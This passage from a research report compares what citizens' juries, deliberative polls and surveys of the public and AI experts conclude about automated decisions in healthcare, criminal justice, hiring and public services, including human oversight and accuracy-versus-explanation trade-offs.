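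| Ireland, 2024 | Should Ireland increase its use of AI in healthcare? | 24 people; six online sessions and a weekend, September to December | Open call, then a balanced lottery among 371 applicants |
| Brussels, published 2026 | What principles and red lines should govern an AI system that shares out electricity in a shortage? | 20 people chosen, nine left at the end; three eight-hour sessions | Online and street campaigns, then a balanced lottery |

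### The conditions they wrote

The Australian jurors watched recorded talks by four experts, questioned the speakers and spent about 18 hours together in Sydney. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) report the 15 recommendations in the jurors' own words. Each recommendation needed 24 votes, and 13 passed unanimously. Two jurors had doubts about extending a right of access to AI beyond citizens and residents. One juror objected to requiring diverse training data, because specialised data might serve minorities better.

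The jurors' main demand was a national charter for AI in healthcare, managed by an independent body whose chair has no ties to the health system or to investors. They also wanted:

- regulators to approve only systems that perform at least as well as current practice
- health workers to have training on a system before they use it on patients
- compulsory monitoring, auditing and reporting once a system is in use
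- patients to be free to accept or refuse AI, and to know the alternatives
- access to AI in healthcare as a right of all Australians

None of the 15 recommendations requires a person to make the final decision, which is surprising because the jurors had listed reduced human contact and empathy among the possible harms. The information booklet they received beforehand may explain this. It states that a health worker in Australia still has to make the final decision (Carter, Aquino and Carolan 2024, *Supplementary methods and results*), so the jurors had little reason to demand a safeguard that apparently already existed.

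Another possible reading is that the jurors were willing to let a machine diagnose alone if it matched current practice, though nobody asked them to vote on that. Three of the booklet's four example systems can work without a clinician. One estimates lung cancer risk from a scan, one analyses 20 seconds of speech for signs of mental illness, and one checks the eyes of people with diabetes. The jurors did not recommend a ban on such systems, although they could have.

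The Irish jurors were much more explicit, basing all 25 recommendations on the belief that AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. They called for a statutory regulator with power to license systems and impose penalties, a separate commissioner to handle public complaints, and contingency plans for when systems fail. But they also backed the early use of low-risk tools, monitored by people, to relieve pressure on services, McCurry reports in *Call for statutory regulator to oversee use of AI in healthcare*.

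The Irish jury's rule for passing a recommendation was fairly forgiving. Saintraint (2025) explains in *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* that jurors rated each one on a scale from "love it" to "loathe it", and it passed if at least 80% could live with it. With all 24 voting, a recommendation could go into the report with up to four jurors opposed, and some of the other 20 might only have tolerated it.

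The RSA's jurors heard from 24 expert witnesses in a project funded by the AI company DeepMind. The charity's staff wrote up the conclusions from summaries the jurors had agreed. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* sets out the jurors' conditions for every stage of a system's life. Developers should train it on unbiased data and collect no more than they need. Independent outsiders should audit it regularly. The law should guarantee an explanation of particular decisions and a right of appeal. Above all, the system should only make predictions, leaving the decision to a trained professional with enough confidence in their own judgement to overrule it.

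*Deliberating the algorithmic future* lists seven principles that the Brussels jurors agreed on. The system must meet everyone's primary needs, favour the disadvantaged, exclude discriminatory data, collect as little data as possible and be open to audit in common language. The other two principles concern oversight. The system must take users' objections into account, and it must not cut anyone off without "validation of the situation". The jurors did not specify whether a person has to do the validating. If an official had to confirm every disconnection, the system might be unusable in a shortage lasting minutes.

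The Brussels question was also less open than it looks. The researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI for this purpose at all, because the project was about designing such a system. One juror complained about this in a questionnaire. The seven principles therefore don't amount to approval of the system. The jurors seem to have had doubts about it after they tried to rank households. In the interview *Ana Pop Stefanija*, Rogliano and Pop Stefanija say the jurors identified 29 kinds of household and gave priority to five. The exercise left Pop Stefanija asking whether technology should decide such things. By the last session, only nine of the 20 people selected were still taking part.

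Of the four juries, only the RSA's dealt with criminal justice, and none dealt with welfare. A limited search in December 2026 found no jury from 2025 or 2026 on automated decisions in welfare, policing or the courts. The more recent panels it did find discussed AI in general. In 2024 the Belgian Federal Government brought together 60 randomly chosen people for a citizens' panel over three weekends. They named human involvement in decisions and human contact as founding principles for AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. They thought AI could offer doctors an objective view but should not replace clinical judgement. A Swiss assembly of 40 people made 20 proposals in November 2025, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* lists meaningful human control as one of the proposals' central themes.

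Jurors in several countries have thus demanded human involvement, even when asked quite different questions. They mean different things by it, though, and the RSA's record is the most useful on this because its jurors discussed concrete cases.

### A person to decide, to check or to deliver the news

The RSA's jurors said the advantages of automated decisions included speed, round-the-clock operation and lower cost. The disadvantages they listed included loss of human contact, lack of empathy and the impossibility of reasoning with a computer. Whether they gave more weight to the advantages or the disadvantages depended on the decision being automated.

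The jurors were most willing to accept AI for the sake of speed when it did work that patients or applicants never see. They were impressed by a tool that marks out anatomy on scans so that specialists can find tumours sooner, and several saw AI as a way to free up doctors. They were more sceptical about automating the NHS's telephone advice line, where a machine would replace a human conversation. In recruitment, they expected an automated system to reply faster than a person, and hoped that unsuccessful applicants would get better feedback. Some still thought that only a human could judge an applicant's personality.

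Jurors were surprisingly open to automated decisions on pay and promotion, where the alternative was a line manager deciding alone. One juror preferred an automated decision because she believed her employer was discriminating against her based on her age.

The jurors insisted on human involvement when a decision had serious consequences. The organisers described a system that predicts whether a patient would benefit from a treatment, which might mean that some patients are refused it. Jurors wanted to hear such a decision face to face, from someone capable of empathy. They also wanted to know the policy behind it, what else they could try and how to challenge it. One juror said that a person was needed "definitely in the delivery but even with the diagnosis".

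On criminal justice, the jurors discussed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham use to estimate the risk that someone they have arrested will reoffend. People at moderate risk can join a programme that lets them avoid prosecution. Some jurors thought the form of contact should depend on the case. A letter might be enough for a drink-driving offence, but a more serious risk called for a visit in person. They wanted custody officers to be able to depart from the tool's forecast, and they wanted a person involved in any appeal.

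A person can therefore be wanted for several jobs, which affect speed and accuracy differently. Someone who only delivers a decision cannot make it less accurate, and delays it by at most the time needed to arrange a conversation. Someone who checks every decision can delay all of them and make some worse. If a person makes the decision and uses the system only for advice, most of the speed may be lost, although the system can still save time in gathering and sorting information. Hearing appeals falls in between, because it takes staff time only in disputed cases.

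Speed and human contact conflict much less if people just want someone to talk to. A machine can match a kidney in seconds and a doctor can still explain what happens next, which is roughly what the UK jurors assumed when they voted for System C. The RSA's jurors also wanted a professional to make significant decisions, which can force a choice between a faster decision and a human one.

Jurors differed on how much they valued human contact. A psychiatric nurse on the RSA's jury argued that people value speaking directly with doctors. Another juror replied that this is a habit people are brought up with, and that later generations may feel differently.

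The RSA also held two workshops on facial recognition for young people from ethnic minorities, mainly men, because it feared that a jury reflecting the whole population would drown them out. Many of the 20 or so participants described being stopped and searched by police, and most of their contact with officers had been bad. A few thought that a perfectly accurate system might treat them more fairly. One said, "AI doesn't have feelings, and discrimination is led by feelings." Others expected a biased police force to use any system in a biased way. These workshops lasted only about two hours and were not mini-publics, but they are a useful check on the juries. Some UK jurors liked System A because an officer could take remorse into account, but the appeal of that probably depends on how officers have treated the person judging it.

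### What the jurors knew about the cost of a human check

As far as their published records show, none of the four juries received a figure for how long human involvement delays decisions or how many errors it adds or removes. Some heard about its drawbacks in general terms.

The Australian booklet went furthest, explaining that staff may defer to a system even when they disagree with it, and may lose skills they no longer practise. The case of the eye-checking device gave jurors some idea of the drawbacks of depending on specialists. People with diabetes should have their eyes examined at least every two years, but in remote communities this often doesn't happen. The device gives an answer within a minute. It agrees with a human specialist on 87% of the images in which the specialist finds disease and on 91% of those in which the specialist finds none. The booklet did not raise the question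 of whether jurors would accept missed or delayed examinations in order to have a specialist do them.

It also presented speed as a possible way to increase human contact, since AI may free health workers to spend more time with patients. That may well happen, but a hospital could equally use the time saved to treat more patients or employ fewer staff. Jurors who expected both faster service and more attention had no reason to weigh one against the other.

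The RSA's jurors heard from an employment lawyer that a recruiter's judgement can change with the time of day. They also learned that HART's forecasts were right 62% of the time, and some doubted that this was good enough. Judging that would require knowing how often custody officers are right without the tool, but the report of the jurors' discussion doesn't give this figure. The police witnesses responded to worries by repeating that an officer considers the forecast alongside other information. This reassured the jurors, but it doesn't show that officers improve on the forecast.

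Whether they do is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system gets a share $e$ of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share $c$ of these errors, but also spoils a share $w$ of the correct decisions by wrongly overruling them. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w,$$

and this is lower than $e$ only if

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

To improve on a system that is right 95% of the time, like System C, a reviewer has to correct a share of its errors more than 19 times as large as the share of its correct decisions they wrongly change. For a system that is right 62% of the time, like HART, about 1.6 times is enough.

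A reviewer who corrects half of all errors and spoils one correct decision in 20 would cut the errors in 1,000 HART decisions from 380 to 221, but would raise the errors in 1,000 System C decisions from 50 to about 73. A reviewer who always defers to the system only adds delay. One of the RSA's jurors suspected that this would be common, saying that such a system in effect makes the decision for you because "people are lazy".

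So the case for a human check is strongest for mediocre systems and weakens as they improve. The RSA's jurors partly saw this. One would have let a system decide only if it were 100% accurate. That standard is too strict if the aim is to minimise errors, because a fallible reviewer can add more errors than they catch long before a system becomes perfect. But a reviewer can also take the blame and notice that a case is unlike anything in the data, and may be better at avoiding the gravest mistakes even while adding minor ones. The jurors mentioned accountability and context repeatedly, so they might have kept the check even after seeing the arithmetic, though nobody has tested this on them.

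### How the conditions compare with expert guidance

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which sets out six principles. A group of specialists in fields including ethics, law, human rights and digital technology produced it after long consultation. The table compares the principles with the juries' conditions. The RSA's jury covered more than health, so some of its entries apply more widely.

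| Point | WHO's experts | Jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People remain in full control of medical decisions | Ireland: AI never replaces people. RSA: AI predicts and a professional decides. Australia: no recommendation |
| Safety | Systems meet requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy before use | Australia: systems at least match current practice |
| Openness | Developers publish enough information beforehand and make systems as explainable as possible | Australia: developers declare purpose, training data and flaws. RSA: legal duty to explain decisions |
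| Redress | People can question decisions and obtain redress | RSA: right of appeal. Ireland: commissioner to handle complaints |
| Equity | The widest possible fair access and use | Australia: access for all, representative data. Ireland: equitable access |
| Monitoring | Continuous assessment during actual use | Australia: compulsory monitoring and reporting. RSA: regular independent audits |
| Staff | Training for health workers and preparation for job losses | Australia and Ireland: training. RSA: training and policies against unemployment |
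| Delivery | No principle on who tells the patient | RSA: someone capable of empathy, face to face for grave decisions |

At this level the public and the experts agree on nearly everything. The Australian jurors wanted their charter to cover the environment, which also appears in WHO's sixth principle. The clearest difference is that the RSA's jurors cared a good deal about who would tell them the decision and how, while WHO's experts concentrated on who controls it. This may reflect the two groups' positions, since anyone can imagine being the patient. The juries also tended to name institutions, such as a regulator, a commissioner or an independent board, while WHO's principles are general enough to suit any country.

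WHO's expert group had discussed the subject at length, so its guidance is closer than any survey to the judgement of experts who have deliberated. But the guidance and the juries' conclusions are not a matched comparison, because the experts were writing principles for the whole world and neither answered the jurors' questions nor used their materials.

There are also reasons to expect the two groups to agree even if their underlying views differ. Few people would reject safety, fairness or accountability in the abstract, and the jurors learned about AI from experts. In Australia, the four witnesses, including an AI ethicist, later co-authored the paper that reported the verdict. If a witness explains that training data can be biased and the jurors then ask for representative data, their agreement with expert guidance partly reflects what the witness told them. The Brussels researchers had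 hoped for an alternative to lists of principles written from above, but noticed that their jurors had produced a list much like those.

Specialists who responded to the juries mostly approved. The Irish Times reported that Richard Greene, the chief clinical information officer of Ireland's health service, welcomed the jury's emphasis on people and called AI an aid to professionals rather than a replacement. Greene had sat on the panel that oversaw the jury, so he was not entirely independent of it. Several of the RSA's witnesses were pleased that jurors asked about accountability and explanation, because they shared those concerns. The employment lawyer concluded that people should still lead recruitment, with limited support from AI.

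One exchange at the RSA's jury came closer to a real disagreement. Some jurors worried that a system might decide which patients were worth an expensive treatment and disadvantage older people. The witness, a health policy analyst, answered that NHS professionals already make such decisions, and asked why it was less acceptable for a machine to help. The question is fair, because if rationing by age is wrong, it is also wrong when a doctor does it. The jurors could reply that patients can argue with a doctor, who has to face them, but that argument is about contact and appeal. It doesn't settle whether a doctor or a machine would ration more fairly.

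Guidance can also differ from a jury in how much it demands. Carter and colleagues compared their jury's recommendations with existing Australian regulation of medical software. The regulator already examined some of what the jurors wanted, including training data. Other demands went beyond the regulator's approach, such as examining a system's effects on patients' outcomes, clinicians and the health system. Carter and colleagues thought health services should take these up. They considered the independent charter more ambitious than a framework or code of conduct. They also pointed out that evaluations of AI in healthcare often focus on overall accuracy and neglect bias, which an informed public might find unjustifiable. This looks like a gap between what the public wants and what developers do, rather than between public and expert opinion.

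### A jury that contradicted the guidelines

Juries sometimes disagree with expert guidance, and an Australian example from outside AI suggests when such disagreement is likely to appear. In *An Australian community jury to consider case-finding for dementia*, Thomas, Sims, Beller and colleagues (2019) asked ten people aged between 50 and 70 whether the health system should encourage general practitioners to practise case-finding. This means testing people over 50 for dementia when they have not noticed symptoms themselves.

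After two days of evidence, the jurors voted unanimously against case-finding. They cited the lack of effective treatment, the possible harm to patients and the financial incentives that might encourage doctors to test. Their verdict conflicted with general practice guidelines, and they proposed changes to those guidelines. The jurors were less favourable to case-finding than they had been at the start, probably partly because of the evidence they heard.

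This was a single small jury, and no panel of general practitioners considered the same question with the same evidence and time, so the comparison is between a deliberating public and a published guideline. The disagreement is still easier to interpret than anything in the table above, because the jurors had to say yes or no to a specific practice.

The Australian jury on AI considered almost the same practice. One of the four cases in its booklet was a system that searches medical records for people with undiagnosed dementia. At the time, researchers used it only to estimate how common dementia was, but doctors might one day use it to find individual patients. Carter and colleagues warned the jurors that dementia had no cure, that some people would get false alarms and that others might not want to know. The earlier jury had said no for much the same reasons.

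The AI jury never voted on the dementia system. The lead facilitator had chosen to help the jurors write general recommendations, and they wrote that the benefits of AI must outweigh its harms. A doctor who favours searching the records could accept that condition, as could any of the ten jurors who voted against case-finding.

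## Surveys that put the same questions to the public and to experts

None of the juries was paired with a panel of experts who answered the same questions. Surveys make that comparison possible because researchers can send one questionnaire to both groups. But respondents answer alone, within minutes and usually without evidence, so a matched survey compares only the two groups' first reactions, not views formed through deliberation. The experts in these surveys build or study AI, and none of the surveys sought out clinicians, judges or recruiters.

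### The values that AI practitioners put first

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 AI practitioners, 755 crowdworkers and a sample of 743 US residents that matched the census on age, race, income and other traits. Crowdworkers do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling the data that developers use to train AI. Removing everyone who failed more than one attention check left 140 practitioners, 607 crowdworkers and 516 residents.

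Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems in general. The public chose safety, performance and privacy most often, with 76% picking safety. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict a preference for performance.

Participants then rated how important values were in a specific setting, such as a clinic that predicts disease or a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Practitioners rated most values lower than the public did, including fairness after adjustment for background. So practitioners cared more about fairness relative to other values, but seemed to care a little less about the list as a whole. The two tasks measure different things, because picking five values out of 12 forces people to set priorities,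 whereas someone who is relaxed about AI can rate every value low without preferring any of them.

Finally, participants said what developers should do when two values conflict. The groups broadly agreed on four of the five conflicts, putting privacy before both performance and fairness, and safety before both autonomy and transparency. The choice between safety and transparency was the closest to the one the UK jurors faced, although safety is not quite the same as accuracy.

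The public split almost evenly between favouring fairness and favouring performance, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. Across all the groups, participants favoured performance for the medical system and fairness for the bank. Similarly, the jurors tended to put accuracy first mainly in healthcare.

Some of this disagreement reflects political leaning more than expertise. Among practitioners, 52% identified as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public, and liberals in general were more likely to put fairness first. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. When they adjusted for politics, gender and other traits, the remaining difference in how practitioners and the public chose between fairness and performance was too small to distinguish from chance. The sample included only 140 practitioners,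 so this result doesn't rule out a real difference.

How the practitioners joined the survey may also have affected the results. Of the original 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the rest came from mailing lists at a large technology company. Practitioners who volunteer for a survey about AI values may care more about fairness than those who don't.

### Enthusiasm, trust and consent

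McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed far more experts for Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, questioning 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults between August and October 2024. The adults came from a panel Pew recruits from randomly chosen addresses, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. The experts had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences, on subjects from technical research to policy and ethics. Nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, so the experts' answers are unweighted and describe only those who replied.

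Among the experts, 56% said AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives (57% of experts and 55% of the public), and both worried more about too little regulation than too much.

The survey also asked whether the AI of the time would make certain decisions better than the people whose job it is to make them. Only 10% of the public thought so for parole, rising to 26% for medical diagnosis. Experts were more confident in AI for several tasks, including loan decisions, but their confidence was also relatively low for parole and hiring. The public's ordering looks much like that of the UK jurors, who accepted an unexplained system much more readily in medicine than in policing. However, the survey question measured what people believed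 AI could do in 2024, not what they would give up for it.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Pew Research Center reports that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The public's figure was 59%, nearly the same as the university experts' and 20 percentage points above the company experts', so the gap between the public and experts on this question depends on which experts a survey recruits. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country.

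*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares 76 practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public. Thirty-one percent of the practitioners would let companies train AI on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Majorities of both groups opposed it (64% of practitioners and 90% of the public).

The question asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and videos, "without explicit informed consent". It did not mention copyright, so some people may have been thinking of privacy rather than authors' rights. The answers also concern how developers build AI, not how a system should make decisions about a person.

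The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting whoever they could reach through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and they asked participants to pass the survey on. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI, although their answers did not differ significantly from the rest of the public's. The 27-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few practitioners, but people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how common each view is in the wider population.

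Practitioners also have a stake in the answer. Loakman and Lin point out that needing permission would slow practitioners' work, and that faster progress can bring them better pay and careers, while members of the public may see their jobs under threat. The two groups could value consent equally in principle and still disagree about requiring it, because the requirement would burden practitioners more.

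The practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey were gloomier than the experts in the US one. Among the practitioners, 33% expected AI to have a good effect on society in the long term, compared with 10% of the public. The practitioners' figure was 23 points below that of the US experts, a gap as large as the one between practitioners and the public. The two surveys differed in country and wording, so the two expert figures are not strictly comparable.

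### Choosing between accuracy and explanation without deliberating

None of these matched surveys asked people whether they would give up accuracy for explanation. Several experiments have asked laypeople this, but none included an expert group. They do allow a comparison between the jurors, who deliberated, and members of the public who did not.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people from the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first few studies, people rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable, even if it performed accurately. Ratings averaged about 3.7 out of 5 in samples matched to the population of each country. In an earlier sample that rated 20 uses of AI, people considered explainability most important for parole decisions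 and least important for organising photographs. People cared more about explanation when the stakes were high and when the system was allocating something scarce.

In the later studies, participants moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, and they did so more when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though these conditions also made explanation seem more important.

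These results are consistent because a rating reflects only how much people value an explanation, while with the slider, as in the jurors' choice of system, people weigh that value against the harm done by errors. If higher stakes increase the harm faster than the value of an explanation, people will rate explanation more highly and still give it up more often.

The lean towards accuracy was modest, though. Based on the published test statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the slider's midpoint. Even this may overstate the preference, because one end of the slider was a system that was "not at all accurate", which hardly anyone would want. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that their definition of accuracy stressed mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

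The slider studies' results fit the jurors' votes on kidneys, where the stakes are high and the resource is scarce. They fit the police case less well, because the stakes of prosecution are also high, yet most jurors rejected the most accurate system. But the slider studies covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance, hiring and standby seats on flights, not crime. High stakes may push people towards accuracy only when they trust the standard for a correct decision, and some jurors in the police case did not.

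#### The jurors' three systems, offered online

Hunsicker, König and Langer provide a more direct comparison in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025). They asked 468 people, mostly in the UK, to imagine choosing an AI system for an organisation. The three options were nearly the same as those given to the jurors, ranging from full transparency with 75% accuracy to no transparency with 95% accuracy. Each participant considered one of four uses: predicting the risk of an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The questionnaire took about seven minutes.

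As in the juries, people put more weight on accuracy in medicine than elsewhere. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. The table shows approximate shares, calculated from the published model's coefficients and averaged over the experiment's other conditions.

| Use | Jurors who chose the 95% system (van der Veer and colleagues) | Online participants who chose it, estimated (Hunsicker and colleagues) |
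|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 86% (strokes), 92% (kidneys) | 43% |
| Hiring | 25% | 29% |
| Criminal justice | 22% | 31% |
| Credit scoring | Not asked | 29% |

Outside medicine, the two groups chose the most accurate system about equally often. In medicine, the jurors were at least twice as likely to choose it. The jurors' five days of evidence may not explain this gap, because the two groups considered different medical cases. Jurors thought a stroke patient had little use for an explanation, whereas someone at risk of an eye disease may have time to ask why and do something about it.

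The groups also received different information about the least accurate system. The jurors learned that it was worse than a human expert, while the online participants read that all three systems were already in use for similar purposes, which makes 75% accuracy sound acceptable. By the model's estimate, about 24% of the online participants chose it in medicine, compared with one vote out of 72 in the jurors' two healthcare cases. People may put explanation first only if the system performs at least as well as a doctor, as the proviso in the Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues also suggests.

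Individual differences mattered much more than the type of decision. What the system was used for and the experiment's other conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. People who tend to trust automated systems preferred accuracy, while those who enjoy getting to know technology preferred transparency. Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge had almost no relation to what they chose, so the preference for transparency among those who enjoy technology may not extend to AI developers. Participants also answered the questions about trust and technology after choosing, so their choices may have influenced their answers.

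All these experiments fixed the options in advance. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) was more open. It asked 488 Germans which risks and benefits they saw in AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes, and how they weighed them. Someone might, for example, accept a greater risk of bias in return for cheaper access to justice. This study had no expert group either. Kieslich and colleagues argue that such evidence is needed because EU risk management relies on experts to decide which risks matter, with no duty to consult the people affected.

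### Experts who see one another's reasons

When people answer a questionnaire only once, two of them may rate a risk differently just because they understand its description differently. The Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgement, is meant to remove such misunderstandings. Each expert gives ratings and reasons anonymously, reads what the others wrote, and can then revise the ratings in the next round. Anonymity makes it harder for an expert's reputation to sway the group.

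*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a three-round survey in which 272 AI experts from many countries rated 24 risks. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. For 18 of the risks, they saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With practical safety measures in place, the chance stayed above 10% for five risks.

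The experts in this study read one another's reasons and could change their minds, so it comes closer to expert deliberation than an ordinary survey does. But the panel included only experts, so the study has no public answers to the same questions. Its questions were also about how likely and how severe various harms are, rather than how much accuracy someone should give up for an explanation or whether a person should make the final decision.

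A public panel could go through the same three rounds, which would come fairly close to a paired comparison. The experts judged developers and governments most responsible for dealing with these risks, and AI users and the general public most vulnerable to them. There is good reason to try a public panel, because the groups the experts considered most vulnerable had no say in the ratings.

The panel's estimates can be consistent with the optimism of the experts in the US survey, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The panel may also have attracted the more worried members of the profession, since taking part meant spending three rounds thinking about risks.

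### Different priorities or just more optimism?

The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years in seven of the ten areas Pew Research Center covered. If experts were simply more optimistic than the public, they would view AI more favourably in every area but rank the areas in much the same order. The rankings would differ if the two groups had different priorities.

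| Area | Public | AI experts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% | 40 |
| School education | 24% | 61% | 37 |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| The economy | 21% | 69% | 48 |
| Arts and entertainment | 20% | 48% | 28 |
| News | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| Elections | 9% | 11% | 2 |

The experts are 30 points more positive on average, but the two groups rank the areas in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). Loakman and Lin likewise found that practitioners were more positive overall but largely agreed with the public on which areas AI helps or harms. The groups seem to differ mostly in optimism, though experts are not more optimistic in every area. Few people in either group expect AI to be good for elections, and more of the experts (61%) than of the public (50%) expect it to do harm there.

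Experts' answers about specific worries look less like general optimism. Similar shares of the public and experts were very worried about inaccurate information (66% and 70%) and bias (55% of each group). But the public was much more likely to be very worried about losing human connection (57% to 37%) and losing jobs (56% to 25%). The public was about equally worried about bias, jobs and human connection, while experts were much more worried about bias than about the other two.

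The public and experts may therefore have a real difference in how much they prioritize human contact, which would fit the RSA jurors' concern about who delivers a decision. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), which did not survey experts, also found this worry among the public. About half of the 5,023 adults surveyed thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

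However, worry depends on both how likely people think something is and how much they would mind it. In the 2024 survey, 64% of the public but only 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. That difference in forecasts could explain much of the difference in worry about jobs, even if experts care as much about unemployment as the public does. The same might be true of worry about losing human connection, but the survey had no separate question about how likely people thought that was.

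Questions that set one value directly against another are a better test of priorities, because they are about what developers should do rather than how things will turn out. The public and practitioners agreed on four out of five of these questions but differed on fairness against performance. Politics explains part of the difference over fairness. The two groups may also differ on consent to the use of data, though the evidence comes from a convenience sample.

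Most of the gap between the public and experts in these surveys seems to come from different expectations of how well AI will turn out, and a smaller part from different priorities. The exact shares are unknown because no survey measured both expectations and priorities in the same people. They are least certain for the kind of question the jurors faced, which stated how accurate each system was. Such a question leaves little room for optimism to affect the answer, so any remaining gap would be a better measure of priorities, but none of the matched surveys put one to both groups.

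## Before-and-after and randomised studies of what deliberation changes

The surveys of experts and the public recorded first reactions, and the juries on AI mostly recorded only a final verdict, so neither can show whether discussion changes people's minds. Since 2022, in several polls, researchers have asked members of the public about AI before and after they deliberated, and some of these polls also included a control group. No panel of experts went through the same process in these polls. Norway is the only country where researchers also asked a group of specialists about one of the same uses of AI, and those specialists had not deliberated.

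### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose 40% of a poll's participants support an AI system before they deliberate and 55% support it afterwards. Over the same weeks, support in a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating rises from 40% to 50%, perhaps because of favourable news. Deliberation then accounts for only 5 of the 15 percentage points. If the control group's support had fallen to 35% instead, deliberation would account for 20 points. With $P$ for the public that deliberates, $C$ for the control group, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the first and second surveys,

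$$\text{effect of deliberation} = (P_1 - P_0) - (C_1 - C_0).$$

Comparing people who deliberate with people who don't measures the effect of deliberation only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Organisers can make that more likely by assigning people to the groups at random, and can check whether the groups start out alike.

Opinions about AI can change a lot over time. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which runs many of these polls, reports that 49.8% of its US participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives before they deliberated. In a new US sample in November 2025, 38.2% thought so before deliberating. That drop of 11.6 points is larger than the rise during either event (4.6 points in 2023 and 9.0 in 2025). The surveys before and after deliberation are much less than two years apart, so opinions probably drift less between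 them, but measuring how much less would require a control group.

Taking part can also change people's answers for reasons that have little to do with what they learn. In May and June 2025 Nesta, a UK innovation foundation, ran 18 workshops with 144 people about Consult, a government tool that uses AI to sort responses to public consultations. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that the share who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%, but the study had no control group. One participant gained confidence because the government was "asking the public about what they think about AI". If others felt the same, some of the extra trust was a reaction to being consulted.

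Comparing participants with a control group that stays at home does not control for this effect, because nobody has consulted the people at home. A better control group would spend the same day deliberating about a different topic.

### A Norwegian poll on decisions about people

The Norwegian poll had such a control group. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked about three decisions that AI could help make: where to settle refugees, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work from sick leave, and whom to release on parole. At the time, Norwegian case managers made all three decisions without AI.

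The researchers invited 24,001 people drawn at random from the population registry, and 207 took part, in June or September 2022. 118 deliberated about AI and 89 about capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* reports that participants received briefing materials on their own topic beforehand, then spent five hours online. An automated moderator guided small groups through policy proposals, and experts answered the groups' questions. At the end, everyone repeated the survey they had completed earlier.

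The supplement to the article, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral. The last column shows the result of the formula above.

| Use of AI | AI group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
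| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

The control group hardly changed, so deliberation accounts for nearly all of the change in the AI group. The effects are slightly higher in the researchers' regression model, at 0.94 for refugees, 0.85 for sick leave and 1.00 for parole. (The supplement's regression table seems to have the refugee and parole labels swapped, since its starting averages match the raw data only if those labels are reversed.) Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly half a point or a little more, so the three effects may well be equal.

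The effect is substantial. Participants moved from near neutral to "support somewhat" on refugees and sick leave, and from slightly against AI in parole decisions to slightly in favour.

Five hours of evidence and discussion made participants more favourable to AI overall, but their order of preference changed much less. Average support for AI in parole decisions was 0.71 points below the average for the other two uses both before and after deliberation. Similarly, in the surveys of experts and the public, experts were more positive overall but ranked the areas of use in much the same order as the public.

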